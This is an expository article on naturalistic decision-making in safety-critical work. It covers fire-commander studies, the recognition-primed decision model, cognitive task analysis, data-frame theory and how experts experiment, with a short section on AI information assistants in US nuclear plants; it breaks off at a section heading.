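# Naturalistic Decision-Making and the Design of Human-AI Systems for Safety-Critical Work

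## Safety-critical work and the study of expert decisions

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions, where time is short, information is incomplete and mistakes have serious consequences. The name also refers to the research community that does this work. *Naturalistic decision making (NDM)* (Gore, Shortland and colleagues, 2023) lists the field's traditional subjects: the armed forces, health and emergency services, firefighting, intelligence, weather forecasting, trading and sport. Work is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people or do grave damage, which is true of many of these subjects, as well as of flying and running a nuclear reactor.

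### Why procedures run out

Organisations that do safety-critical work have good reason to write many procedures, but the people who write them have to imagine each situation in advance. Human-factors researchers describe a gap between "work as imagined" and "work as done". Militello (2026) points out in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that designers tend to build technology around typical operations, which are rare in fast-changing settings.

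A railway case shows how the gap opens when conditions change but a rule stays the same. Train drivers kept passing stop signals. It looked like inattention, and the first remedies included a "Keep the Focus" programme. Then a research team interviewed the drivers and watched them work. As Klein and Wright (2016) retell the case in *Macrocognition*, each signal had several lights, and the red one was always on, so it gave drivers no information. Traffic had outgrown the stations, and signals now stood so close together that drivers could not always tell which one was for their line. Trains had also grown longer, which left some signals behind the cab and out of sight.

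People respond to that gap by adapting, which means changing what they do to fit conditions that the plan or procedure did not cover. Adaptation also happens outside disasters. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services*, a study of how ambulance crews adjust during missions, counted an episode as a "critical incident" if it triggered an action that strongly affected the result, whether or not anyone was critically ill. More procedures would narrow the gap without closing it, because someone still has to work out what kind of situation they are in before they know which procedure applies.

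### Automation, autonomous systems and AI assistants

Machines now do a good deal of safety-critical work, and it helps to distinguish the main kinds of automation because they leave different tasks to people.

Automation carries out a function its designers specified in advance, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. A person watches and steps in when something happens that the designers did not plan for. In September 2026, Patel reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University had, in an experiment, adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States.

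An autonomous system has more freedom to choose its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step. A driverless car finding its way through roadworks is a familiar example. Gore and colleagues' collection includes research on a drone that adjusts how it talks to survivors of a mass-casualty event to get them out faster.

An AI assistant, as most workplaces now use the term, is a language model that staff consult in ordinary words, while the staff themselves decide and act. US nuclear plants took up such assistants on a large scale in 2026. In August the Californian firm Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, available to the whole US fleet after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), staff can use one tool to ask about regulations, industry standards and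 technical reports, and another to find past operating events by meaning instead of by keyword. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. In the same month NuScale Power, a designer of small reactors, announced that it was adopting a comparable tool. This tool is expected to cut search times by up to 80 per cent (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026), though that figure does not cover the engineering decisions that follow.

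So far these tools help staff find information. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not want machines making decisions that could affect how a plant runs, and expects people to stay involved for a very long time, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). A third NIVA tool, for troubleshooting, may make it hard to keep machines out of such decisions. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation by the project's managers at the Electric Power Research Institute, describes the tool's purpose as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. In March Austin scheduled the module for the second quarter of the year, but in August Atomic Canyon was still developing it and aimed to begin a pilot before the year's end. Planning for a component that has started to fail goes well beyond looking up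 a regulation, because the plan affects what staff do when they have to adapt, even if a person approves it.

### From the laboratory to the fireground

Psychologists had studied decisions for decades before anyone used the word "naturalistic". Early researchers borrowed mathematics from game theory and economics or used statistical models to demonstrate biases, and they ran most of their tests in laboratories. In the first chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the founding book of naturalistic decision-making, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argue that researchers had put nearly all their effort into the "decision event", in which one person surveys a known, fixed set of options, weighs the likely consequences of each and chooses.

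They illustrate the misfit with a fire. A commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building where a laundry chute is burning. In the decision-event picture, the commander lists the possible actions (attack the basement, go to the roof, search for residents, call for help and so on) and rates each one on every goal, such as saving lives, saving the structure or sparing the crew. Each goal carries a weight. The score of an action is then

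w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where w is the weight of a goal and r the action's rating on it, and the commander picks the highest score. Gary Klein, a psychologist who had been interviewing fire commanders, found that they reported nothing of the kind. They put their effort into working out what sort of fire they faced and then considered one plausible action at a time, a pattern that Klein set out as the recognition-primed decision model.

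Another worry was that laboratory tasks leave out whatever drives the behaviour. Orasanu and Connolly cite a study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a simulation from those they recommended in court. Laboratory researchers also tended to give students unfamiliar tasks so that past experience would not affect the results, but this made the tasks unsuitable for studying what experience does for people.

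During the 1980s several researchers, including Klein and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, independently began studying decisions at work. In one study, Beth Crandall and Roberta Calderwood found that experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise the onset of a life-threatening infection 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests could confirm it. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute started a programme to make decision research more useful to people in the field, and Orasanu, who ran it, brought the scattered investigators together. More than 30 of them met for three days in Dayton, Ohio, in September 1989, where they coined the name "naturalistic decision-making". The US Navy had its own reason to attend, because a year earlier its cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. The 1993 book came out of the meeting.

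Some laboratory researchers were not persuaded. Members of the field later set out their position in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, and the article drew 16 commentaries, whose common theme was that the field needed more rigorous, controlled methods. Klein and Wright concede that the lack of control raises fair doubts, but answer that researchers who followed this advice would no longer be doing naturalistic work. That reply is a better defense of the field's identity than of its findings. Their stronger point is that some skills take ten or twenty years to develop, so researchers won't discover them by testing beginners.

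Researchers soon applied the same approach beyond decisions, to planning, making sense of confusing events and the growth of expertise. In 2003 the community widened its scope under the heading of "macrocognition", a term that was already a few years old. It refers to thinking as people do it in complex work, as opposed to "microcognition", the laboratory study of components such as working memory.

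### The settings it studies

Orasanu and Connolly name eight features that mark the field's settings and that earlier research had often ignored:

1. Ill-structured problems. The fire commander arrives knowing almost nothing about the fire, and no single accepted procedure or correct answer exists.
2. Uncertain, changing environments. A small fire five minutes ago may be a large one now.
3. Shifting, vague or competing goals. Saving the building gives way to saving the people in it.
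4. Loops of action and feedback. A doctor may prescribe a drug both to treat an infection and to find out which infection it is.
5. Time stress.
6. High stakes for the people deciding.
7. Several players, who may not share one picture of what is going on.
8. Organisational goals and norms, which can override personal preference.

They do not offer the list as a strict definition, and few settings are extreme on all eight counts. The list omits experience because it belongs to the person and not the setting, but the book's editors, who study people who know the work, treat it as equally essential.

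### How researchers gather the evidence

Much expert skill is hard for others to see and hard for the expert to put into words. Researchers study it with cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide. The term dates from the 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical tasks and leaving people with the mentally demanding ones. The best-established of these methods is the critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues published in 1989. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 36 studies that used the critical decision method, more than used any other technique.

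The interviewer spends up to two hours on one difficult incident, going over it several times. Suppose the interviewee is the commander at the laundry-chute fire.

In the first pass, the commander recalls the incident from beginning to end. There was no smoke or flame at the front of the building. Through a basement window at the side, the commander saw that the chute was on fire and that the fire was spreading to the basement ceiling, and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that it had already passed the second floor. The commander returned to the front, where smoke was now pouring from the eaves, called a second unit, and told the crews to stop fighting the fire and search room by room. Everyone got out, but the building was gutted.

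Next the two of them put the events on a timeline and mark where the commander's understanding changed. This case has at least three such points: the basement window, the crews' report and the smoke at the eaves.

On the third pass, the interviewer asks what the commander noticed at each point, what it seemed to mean, and what the commander expected to happen next. The order to attack from above makes sense only if the commander believed the fire was still low in the building, so the crews' report contradicted what the commander expected. The commander then inferred from the smoke at the eaves that the fire had climbed the chute to the fourth floor and run along the corridor to the front. A record of the orders alone would not include this reasoning.

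In the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks, for example, what would have happened if smoke had been showing at the eaves on arrival, or whether a newcomer would have walked round to the side and what they would have missed. Researchers have also used the same four passes well beyond emergencies. In *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations*, members of the public went through them to explain how they had decided whether to take a test.

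A study of sepsis, the body's dangerous and easily missed reaction to infection, shows how such interviews can be used in training. Militello trained a team at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, and the team interviewed 14 physicians and collected accounts of 23 incidents. At least two analysts listed the cues the physician had used in each incident, then settled their differences. From these lists the team built six training scenarios in a simulator. They packed a mannequin's hands and feet in ice, for example, because the interviews had shown that cold extremities were an important sign. The team then tried three sepsis scenarios on 18 physicians, who recognised the condition in 19 of 54 runs. The experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of the novices, which Militello takes as evidence that experience helps. But the trial was too small to measure the experts' advantage reliably,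 and the 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.5 to 13.8, is compatible with no difference. The interviews did give the hospital realistic training material, and it still runs the scenarios in 45 sessions a year.

Studies in this field usually have few participants. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* draws on ten outbreak responders, each with at least ten years' experience, and reports that new interviews usually stop adding information after five or six experts. Samples this small may be enough to identify which cues experts use, but not to establish how often they use them or how well the cues work. On reliability, Militello cites research in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months later, though a consistent account can still be wrong.

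The method also requires a skilled interviewer, so Militello and Robert Hutton devised a simpler version in the 1990s. Instead of searching for one rich incident, the interviewer asks short questions about aspects of expertise, such as spotting anomalies or improvising, and gives the expert a ready-made scenario to work through. After a six-hour workshop, graduate students with no background in the method could get relevant and accurate information from firefighters and naval technicians.

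### Two disputes

Interviews like these produce stories, lists of cues and timelines rather than equations, and researchers disagree about whether they should produce equations. A formal model of adaptation uses mathematics or computation, with stated variables and rules, to describe how a person or system changes its behaviour. Critics say such models poorly capture what experts do when conditions change. Experts form expectations about what should happen next, mentally simulate events step by step, and sometimes act on the real system partly to learn how it will respond. Modellers can reply that an account cannot be tested if it is too vague to write down as rules.

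The other dispute is about how the machine should support its user. Developers already use the critical decision method to plan software. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design of a Congenital Heart Disease Clinical Decision Support System*, for example, compares how heart specialists and emergency physicians reason about the same kind of patient. But knowing how experts reason does not settle what the machine should do. It might give the user a finished recommendation to accept or reject, or it might provide information for the user's own reasoning from the start of the task, before there are any options to choose between. Researchers disagree about which arrangement leaves people better able to cope with a wrong recommendation or a situation nobody designed for.

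## How experts use expectations and mental simulation

Gary Klein and his colleagues arrived at the recognition-primed decision model unexpectedly. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) report that fire commanders considered only one option most of the time. The researchers had expected commanders who were short of time to narrow the choice to two options and compare those, which they thought was a radical idea.

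### The fire commander study

In 1985 the researchers interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience and had at least 12. The officers gave 32 accounts of fires and rescues that had tested them. The researchers marked 156 "decision points" in these accounts, moments when the commander could have done something else. The officers seldom thought of these moments as decisions. The interviewers often had to establish that an alternative existed by asking what a foolish novice might have done, or by suggesting something themselves.

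At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. At 18 points, just under 12 per cent, the commander weighed options against each other. The other 11 involved something so unfamiliar that the commander had to invent a response. By the commanders' own estimates, 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. When commanders did compare options, they usually chose between them on one consideration. One commander, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, used a hand ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

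Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single disaster, a week-long fire at an oil pumping station. The crews came from six small towns and had never seen anything like it. They struggled for two days, stopped on the third to plan, and eventually succeeded largely because of consultants who knew such fires. "Our heads were like stone," the commander recalled. These were fire chiefs, but without experience of this kind of fire they fell back on listing and debating options.

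The figures have real weaknesses. The officers were recalling events, a few more than five years old, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would code an account the same way. A commander might also compare options without being aware of it. Klein replies, in a chapter of a 1993 book he co-edited, that nobody can prove something isn't happening, so those who believe in a hidden comparison must show it. That is fair, but the study is still evidence only about what commanders consciously do. The officers were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because the interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons and the officers kept insisting that they had not made any.

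### From recognition to action

The laundry-chute fire was one of the 32 incidents. Commanders know to get above a fire that is climbing a vertical shaft. The captain in charge saw the burning chute, sent hoses to the floors above and never considered evacuating the building. In the simplest form of the recognition-primed decision model, the expert matches the situation to a known type and acts, as the captain did. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Aviation Environments* (Simpson, 2001) gives an example from flying, in which an experienced pilot immediately recognises a pattern of instrument readings as ice in the carburettor.

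Klein holds that recognizing a situation gives an expert plausible goals, relevant cues, expectations and typical actions all at once. The captain's goal was to put the fire out before it spread. The cue to watch was how far up the chute the flames had climbed. The captain expected the crews to get above the fire in time, and the typical action was to send in the hoses.

A rule such as "If the crew is in danger, pull them out" is of little use unless the commander can recognize when the crew is in danger. One officer interviewed by Klein and colleagues ordered a crew off a roof because it felt spongy underfoot, a sign that fire was burning below. To inexperienced firefighters, all roofs can feel spongy. The researchers had expected officers to make such judgements by recalling particular past fires, but found only three instances of this. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning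 building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. For the most part, the officers had seen so many fires that the individual cases had merged into types.

Sometimes a situation fits no type the expert knows, or stops fitting the one the expert had in mind. The expert then has to work out what is going on before deciding what to do. Klein's 1993 diagram of the model includes a loop for this diagnosis, in which the expert checks whether the situation is familiar and whether events are going as expected. If either check fails, the expert reassesses the situation and gathers more information. The captain did this at the front of the building, when the fire appeared in an unexpected place.

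Sometimes the situation is clear but the obvious action is doubtful, so the expert imagines carrying it out. If it works, the expert does it. If it runs into trouble, the expert tries to modify it, and if that fails, rejects it and turns to the next most typical action. Simpson describes this as a quick go/no-go check. An expert who has no time for it acts and makes corrections along the way. Klein uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for settling on the first option that is good enough. The advantage for a fire commander is always having an action ready, whereas someone filling in a table of options has nothing to go on until the table is complete.

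The captain checked an action this way after calling for more crews. The hoses already in the building were at the back and full of water, so dragging them to the front would take longer than waiting for fresh crews to bring their own. The captain therefore gave the front stairs to the new crews. This comes close to comparing two options by time, so the distinction between checking one action and comparing two is less clear than the study's percentages suggest.

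### When an expectation fails

Expectations are useful because they can turn out to be wrong, and the most useful ones specify how soon something should happen. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer aimed hoses at what looked like the source. If the water had been reaching it, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it did not, the officer concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

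Another officer led a crew into a house and turned a hose on flames at the back. The water had little effect, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. The officer had no idea why, but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the officer had noticed a mismatch, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together and here they did not. Their explanation is plausible, but the officer described the fire ten years after it happened, and only three of the study's 156 decision points depended on a mismatch of this kind.

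Expectations also affect what people notice. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) call this the "expectation loop" in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, a review for the US Army. People's understanding of a situation leads them to expect certain things, and they direct their attention accordingly. Someone who misreads a situation may therefore look away from the evidence against their reading. While the chute fire seemed confined to the back of the building, the captain had little reason to watch the front stairs.

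Data-frame theory describes what people do after a surprise. Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced it in 2006, according to Klein's summary, *Data-Frame Theory*. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* notes that it has become more popular among naturalistic researchers than any other theory of sensemaking, the effort to understand a confusing situation. A frame is a story, script or map that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. One or two early facts suggest a frame, which then affects what the person counts as data.

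Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, distinguish six things people do with frames. People elaborate a frame by filling in detail, and question it when something does not fit. They may then preserve it by explaining the misfit away, compare it with a rival, replace it with a new one (reframe), or seek a frame if they no longer have one. People do not go through these in a fixed order.

In the chute fire, the captain first judged that the fire could not have climbed far, because someone had presumably called soon after it started and the engine had come quickly. The first crew took a hose to the first floor and reported that the fire was already past it. A second hose went to the second floor, which the fire had also passed, and a third went to the third floor, which was burning too. By then, the captain had been there about three minutes. Each time the fire was higher than expected,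 the captain moved the attack up a floor but kept the same frame, that hoses could still contain the fire.

At the front of the building, the captain saw flames rolling across the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing and replaced that frame with one in which the whole building was at risk. This changed all four products of recognition. The goal was now to get people out. The cue to watch was now the front stairway, which had hardly mattered before but was the way out. The captain now expected that the fire might spread faster than people could leave. The typical action was now to call a second alarm and start searching, and about twenty people got out.

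Elsewhere in the same report, Klein and colleagues say that the captain saw smoke coming from the eaves, and do not mention flames on the landing. In each version the captain's thinking changes at the front of the building, but what the captain saw there differs, so it would be unwise to base much theory on the details of one incident.

The captain had reason not to question the frame sooner, even if the delay looks like a mistake in hindsight. Crews' reports can be mistaken, and a commander who dropped the plan at every surprise would never put a fire out. Data-frame theory provides useful terms for describing what the captain did, but it does not specify how many surprises should lead someone to abandon a frame, or predict when a person will question it instead of adjusting it.

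Sieck and colleagues also compared how experts and novices handle frames. They gave six expert and six novice US Army specialists in information operations a series of 11 to 17 short reports, based on real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia and mixed with irrelevant messages. In one scenario, an unsolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which spread when refugees moved to another camp. Both groups searched for causes and connections in much the same way, but the experts found more of them and were more willing to doubt a report. The novices tended to take reports at face value and to dismiss important ones as irrelevant.

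At first the researchers concluded that there was little point in teaching novices to think like experts, because what novices lacked was knowledge of how things work. In further experiments with such specialists, however, experts asked better questions about evidence that did not fit and tried harder to understand a situation before planning a response. Novices might learn these habits, which the first comparison could easily have missed because it included only twelve people.

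### Running events forwards and backwards

Mental simulation means imagining, step by step, how a situation came about or how an action would play out. At the front of the building, the captain used it to reconstruct how the fire had moved up the chute and along the corridor to produce the scene there. An expert can test a diagnosis this way. If no believable sequence of events leads to the present scene, the diagnosis is probably wrong.

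The test can also fail badly. In 1973 an Israeli general had to judge why an airliner had strayed over Sinai. It seemed about to land, then turned and fled west. The general tried to imagine an honest pilot doing this, could not, and decided that fighters should force it down. It was a Libyan passenger flight that had lost its way, and 108 people died. Klein writes that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better strategy, which seems too generous. The general took his failure to imagine an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the person knows about the case, here about what a confused airline crew might do.

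To check a plan, an expert simulates it forwards in time. One rescue officer found an unconscious driver in a wrecked car whose doors would not open. The standard procedure was to pry the car open with a hydraulic tool, and others at the scene were shouting for it. But the posts holding up the roof were almost severed, so the officer imagined pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out through the top, including the angle, how to turn the body and where to put the board that would support the driver's back. The officer went through the plan at least twice, found no problem and gave the order. The plan worked, although the driver's legs turned out to be stuck under the dashboard and other firefighters had to free them.

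A similar oversight nearly killed a woman in another rescue. She lay semi-conscious and face down across the bars of a sign above a highway. In less than a minute, the commander imagined and rejected a harness and a strap, because both fasten at the front, and then a new way of using the strap, because it would have been too hard to explain to the crew. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which fastens easily from behind, but the commander did not consider its size. Ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slid through it, into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised that a rope tied to her wrists would have held her. Imagining one action at a time is quick, but it can miss workable options that the commander doesn't think of.

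People leave things out of a mental simulation because they can keep only a few in mind. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein put the usual limit at about three moving parts and six steps, a rule of thumb drawn from cases like these. The car rescue fits well enough, since the roof, the driver's body and the board make three parts, and the legs would have been a fourth. Experience extends the limit, because a commander can treat "get a hose to the second floor" as one step, while a beginner would have to think through each part.

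A mental simulation that can be made to fit any evidence is more dangerous than one that leaves something out. Someone attached to a story can usually add a detail to explain each awkward fact. Sieck and colleagues call the arguments people use for this "knowledge shields". They also write of "bending the map", as when a driver passes a lake that is not on the map and decides that the map is old, or doesn't find the expected junction and assumes it must be round the next bend. Part of their evidence came from 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, most or all of them by the firm's own researchers.

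Each excuse is reasonable, but they all have to be true together. If there are five independent excuses, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A driver who judges each excuse as it comes up never works out their combined probability, and so never notices that a single alternative, being on the wrong road, would explain everything.

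### The same pattern in other trades

Klein's group went on to look for recognition in other kinds of work. His chapter in the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues gives the share of decision points that people handled by recognition, without comparing options:

| Who decided | Decision points | By recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study: experts | 48 | 58% |
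| City fire commanders, second study: novices | 33 | 46% |
| Forest-fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The first figure stands out partly because the researchers included trivial decisions in the first study. In the second, they kept only non-routine decisions, and the experts' share was 58 per cent. They also counted a decision as a comparison if there was any sign that the person had even briefly contrasted two options, which lowers the share for recognition. Klein cites a 1987 check of the coding method, in which coders agreed 87 to 94 per cent of the time.

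Klein concludes that recognition is the most frequent strategy even for difficult decisions. The table supports this for experienced people, though only barely for the forest-fire commanders. Klein and Wright say the model accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of firefighters' decisions, which fits the first study but not the second. The gap between experts and novices in the second study is in the direction Klein would expect, but with so few decision points it could easily be chance.

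The forest-fire commanders used recognition for 56 per cent of decisions about fighting the fire, but for only 39 per cent of decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command. In one firefighting decision, they planned to move crews along a convenient road until a staff member pointed out that a slight change of wind could bring the fire across it. They imagined that happening and switched to another road without comparing the merits of the two. The design engineers in the table were not under time pressure but still used recognition for 60 per cent of their decisions, so time pressure cannot fully explain why experts rely on it.

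These studies all came from Klein's own group. Klein and Wright also list replications among military leaders, firefighters and managers of offshore drilling platforms. Klein co-wrote the military study, so Skriver's offshore work is better evidence that other researchers find the same pattern in another trade.

In 1988, Klein and colleagues predicted, based on their interviews with fire commanders, that people under time pressure would ignore a decision aid that offered them options, or perform worse with it. They expected an aid that helped people understand the situation to improve their performance. They had not tested either kind of aid.

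## How experts act in order to find out

The officer at the plastics factory who waited for the smoke to whiten was testing a theory about the fire while fighting it. Unlike a mental simulation, experimenting on the real system can reveal something the expert would never have imagined, but it can also do damage.

Researchers have written much less about how experts act in order to find out than about expectations and mental simulation. Hutton (2019), in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*, quotes a list that Klein and two colleagues drew up in 2000 of the main kinds of thinking in complex work. The list includes mental simulation, planning and managing uncertainty, but not experimentation, although it ends with "and so forth". Laboratory psychologists have studied experimentation more directly, but mostly in beginners. Kimmel, in *Inviting systemic self-organization*, reviews decades of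 studies in which people ran simulated towns, companies and firefights, the largest with 2,000 variables, and notes that few researchers have checked whether experts do any better. The evidence on experts therefore comes mostly from incidents and theory.

### Four kinds of test

In a diagnostic probe, someone changes one thing and watches what happens. Lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft twice in the first minute after its launch in November 1969, and the readings in Mission Control became unintelligible. John Aaron, the controller in charge of the electrical system, remembered a similar pattern from an earlier test, in which the unit that processed the readings had lost its normal power. He asked for the crew to try an obscure switch that put this unit on its auxiliary setting. The readings came back, and the crew could then reconnect the fuel cells, which the lightning had disconnected.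 Aaron based his guess on a pattern he recognized, and trying the switch tested it. If he had been wrong, they would have lost a few seconds.

A reversible first step moves towards the goal but can be undone if it causes problems. In April 1988 a large section of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and the pilots could not know how the damaged aeroplane would handle at landing speed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, they lowered the wing flaps in stages. The aeroplane became harder to control beyond the setting marked 5, so the captain went back to 5. Control also worsened below 170 knots, so the captain held that speed until the runway, though it was much faster than usual. A flight attendant had died when the roof tore away, but everyone else survived.

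Some treatments also serve as tests. When a patient with suspected sepsis has dangerously low blood pressure, doctors often give a "fluid challenge", a measured amount of fluid run quickly into a vein while they watch how the heart responds. If the heart pumps out more blood, they can consider giving more fluid. If it does not, more fluid may do harm, and they turn to other treatments, such as drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They would probably have given some fluid anyway, so the test adds little to what they would already have done.

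Everyday shortcuts are the least visible kind of test. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, cites research showing that even nuclear operators, whose work is tightly prescribed, repeatedly modify their instructions. He considers this quite rational, because whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the operator has several in hand and not enough time. Civil servants can even go on strike by following their rules exactly. If a worker skips a check and nothing bad happens, the worker learns, or at least comes to believe, that the check was unnecessary. Unlike Aaron, who knew what to look for after the switch moved, someone taking a shortcut has seldom decided beforehand what would count as a warning, and may not think of the shortcut as a test at all.

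### Schön and Weick on learning by acting

*The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), by the philosopher Donald Schön, gives the best-known account of how professionals experiment, based on studies of architects, psychotherapists, engineers and others. Schön's term "reflection-in-action" means rethinking what one is doing while still doing it, usually after a surprise. Schön describes three ways an action can serve as an experiment. People may act simply to see what happens. They may act to get a particular result, and keep the change if they like its overall effects. Or they may act to decide between competing explanations. One action can serve all three purposes at once. The Aloha captain's use of the flaps was mainly the second kind of experiment. The captain wanted to fly more slowly, disliked what happened to the controls and reversed the change.

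Schön admits that such experimenters are not neutral. A scientist is supposed to try to disprove a hypothesis, whereas a professional wants to change the situation and so tries to make the hypothesis come true. Schön relies on good practitioners to notice when the situation resists. That is a weak safeguard, given how easily the drivers who "bent the map" explained away what they saw. Schön's main example is also a forgiving one, in which an architecture teacher reworks a student's design on paper. Schön points out that a sketch lets the designer slow down and take moves back, which a pilot or a surgeon often can't do.

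In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), which draws on the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the organisational theorist Karl Weick argues that people often cannot tell what situation they are in until they act and see the result. Action is therefore part of sensemaking, not only a result of it. This creates a dilemma in a crisis, because the action that would help people understand the crisis may also make it worse, while caution leaves them confused.

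Weick also argues that people become committed to actions they have taken freely, publicly and irreversibly. They look for reasons the action was right, and those reasons then affect what they notice. If so, a reversible step has a psychological advantage as well as a physical one, because the person who took it feels less need to defend it. Weick bases his argument on disasters and other people's research on commitment, so extending it to emergencies is plausible but has not been tested directly.

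### Drifting towards the edge

Rasmussen extended this idea to error, arguing that many errors are experiments that failed in an unforgiving environment. People who are getting better at a job have to find out how fast they can go and which checks they can drop, and sometimes the only way to find a limit is to overstep it. If the environment is forgiving, they can notice and correct the problem, but otherwise the same act causes an accident that an investigator calls human error. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente add that better training or a perfect interface will not remove these errors, because they come from how people learn. They conclude that designers should make errors easier to recover from. They also describe errors that occur when one habit or rule interferes with another, so they do not treat every error as a failed experiment.

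The 1997 paper extends this from individuals to whole organisations. Rasmussen pictures work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People are free to vary how they work within these boundaries, and they do so constantly as local conditions change. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

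Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of safe operation, whereas random variation alone would not move it in any particular direction. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while someone keeps them going.

Workers may not notice the drift, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. If someone breaches one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. Each person's safety boundary also depends on what other people have done to the other layers, often in departments that person never sees.

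Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram shows how extra equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. The company had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and the crew worked under time pressure. Each of these decisions made sense to the person who made it. The official inquiry heard that the company's ferries had sailed with their doors open before without coming to harm. Nobody had set out to test whether this was safe, but anyone who knew of those voyages could have wrongly concluded that it was.

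The model's most useful point is that a long run of harmless shortcuts may show only that the other defences were still in place. The evidence for the drift itself is weaker. Rasmussen relies on court reports from Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all cases where work did cross the boundary. They can't show how often organisations drift and then stop, or how often the same daily variation leads to safer ways of working. The model also gives no way to measure how far a particular ferry or reactor is from the boundary.

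Rasmussen doubts that widening the safety margin will help much, because people tend to use up the extra room. He suggests this happened with ships' radar and anti-lock brakes. A redesign may even reduce safety if it makes the loss of control more sudden. He thinks it is more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it.

### What makes a test affordable

Whether an expert can risk experimenting depends partly on whether the action can be undone. The Aloha captain could raise the flaps again. Doctors cannot easily remove half a litre of fluid once they have given it, so for some patients they test the effect by raising the legs, which sends blood towards the heart much as a dose of fluid would. They watch the heart's output for about a minute, then lower the legs, and the blood runs back.

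Feedback also has to come quickly. *Unreliable numbers*, a 2015 paper on error and design, points out that a mistake need do no harm if someone notices and repairs it fast enough, apart from any harm caused by the delay. Slow feedback is also harder to interpret. Kimmel, drawing on the work of the economist John Sterman, explains that people learn slowly when effects are delayed and several things change together, because they cannot separate the effects of their actions from what the system would have done anyway. Changing one thing at a time works only in the simplest systems, because in more complicated ones the variables affect each other and there isn't time to try every combination. This seriously limits diagnostic probes, which depend on being able to tell what caused a change.

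Experts who test something also need time to act on the result. Schön calls the period in which action can still make a difference the "action-present". It can last months on a building project but only seconds in a cockpit. The Aloha pilots tried the flaps while they still had enough height and distance to respond. If they had discovered the same problem just above the runway, everyone on board might have died.

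Finally, someone must have the authority to try. The Apollo flight director did not recognise the switch Aaron named, but passed the request on. In many workplaces a junior specialist would not have dared to ask. *Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors* lists a climate of blame, time pressure and strong negative emotions among the conditions that may prevent people from learning from their mistakes. It also lists small consequences, so people may learn least from the safest tests. The same study found that professionals can see their workplace as both open about errors and quick to blame, so a manager who encourages openness does not necessarily remove the fear of trying something.

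Safety-critical work often makes it hard for experts to learn by acting, for several reasons at once. Some outcomes, such as a collapsed floor, can't be reversed. A doctor may wait days to learn whether an antibiotic was the right one, and a fire commander has only minutes to act. Backup systems protect people from the effects of a mistake but also hide those effects from whoever made it. Managers restrict improvisation, often with good reason, because a previous attempt ended badly.

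### The case against improvised tests

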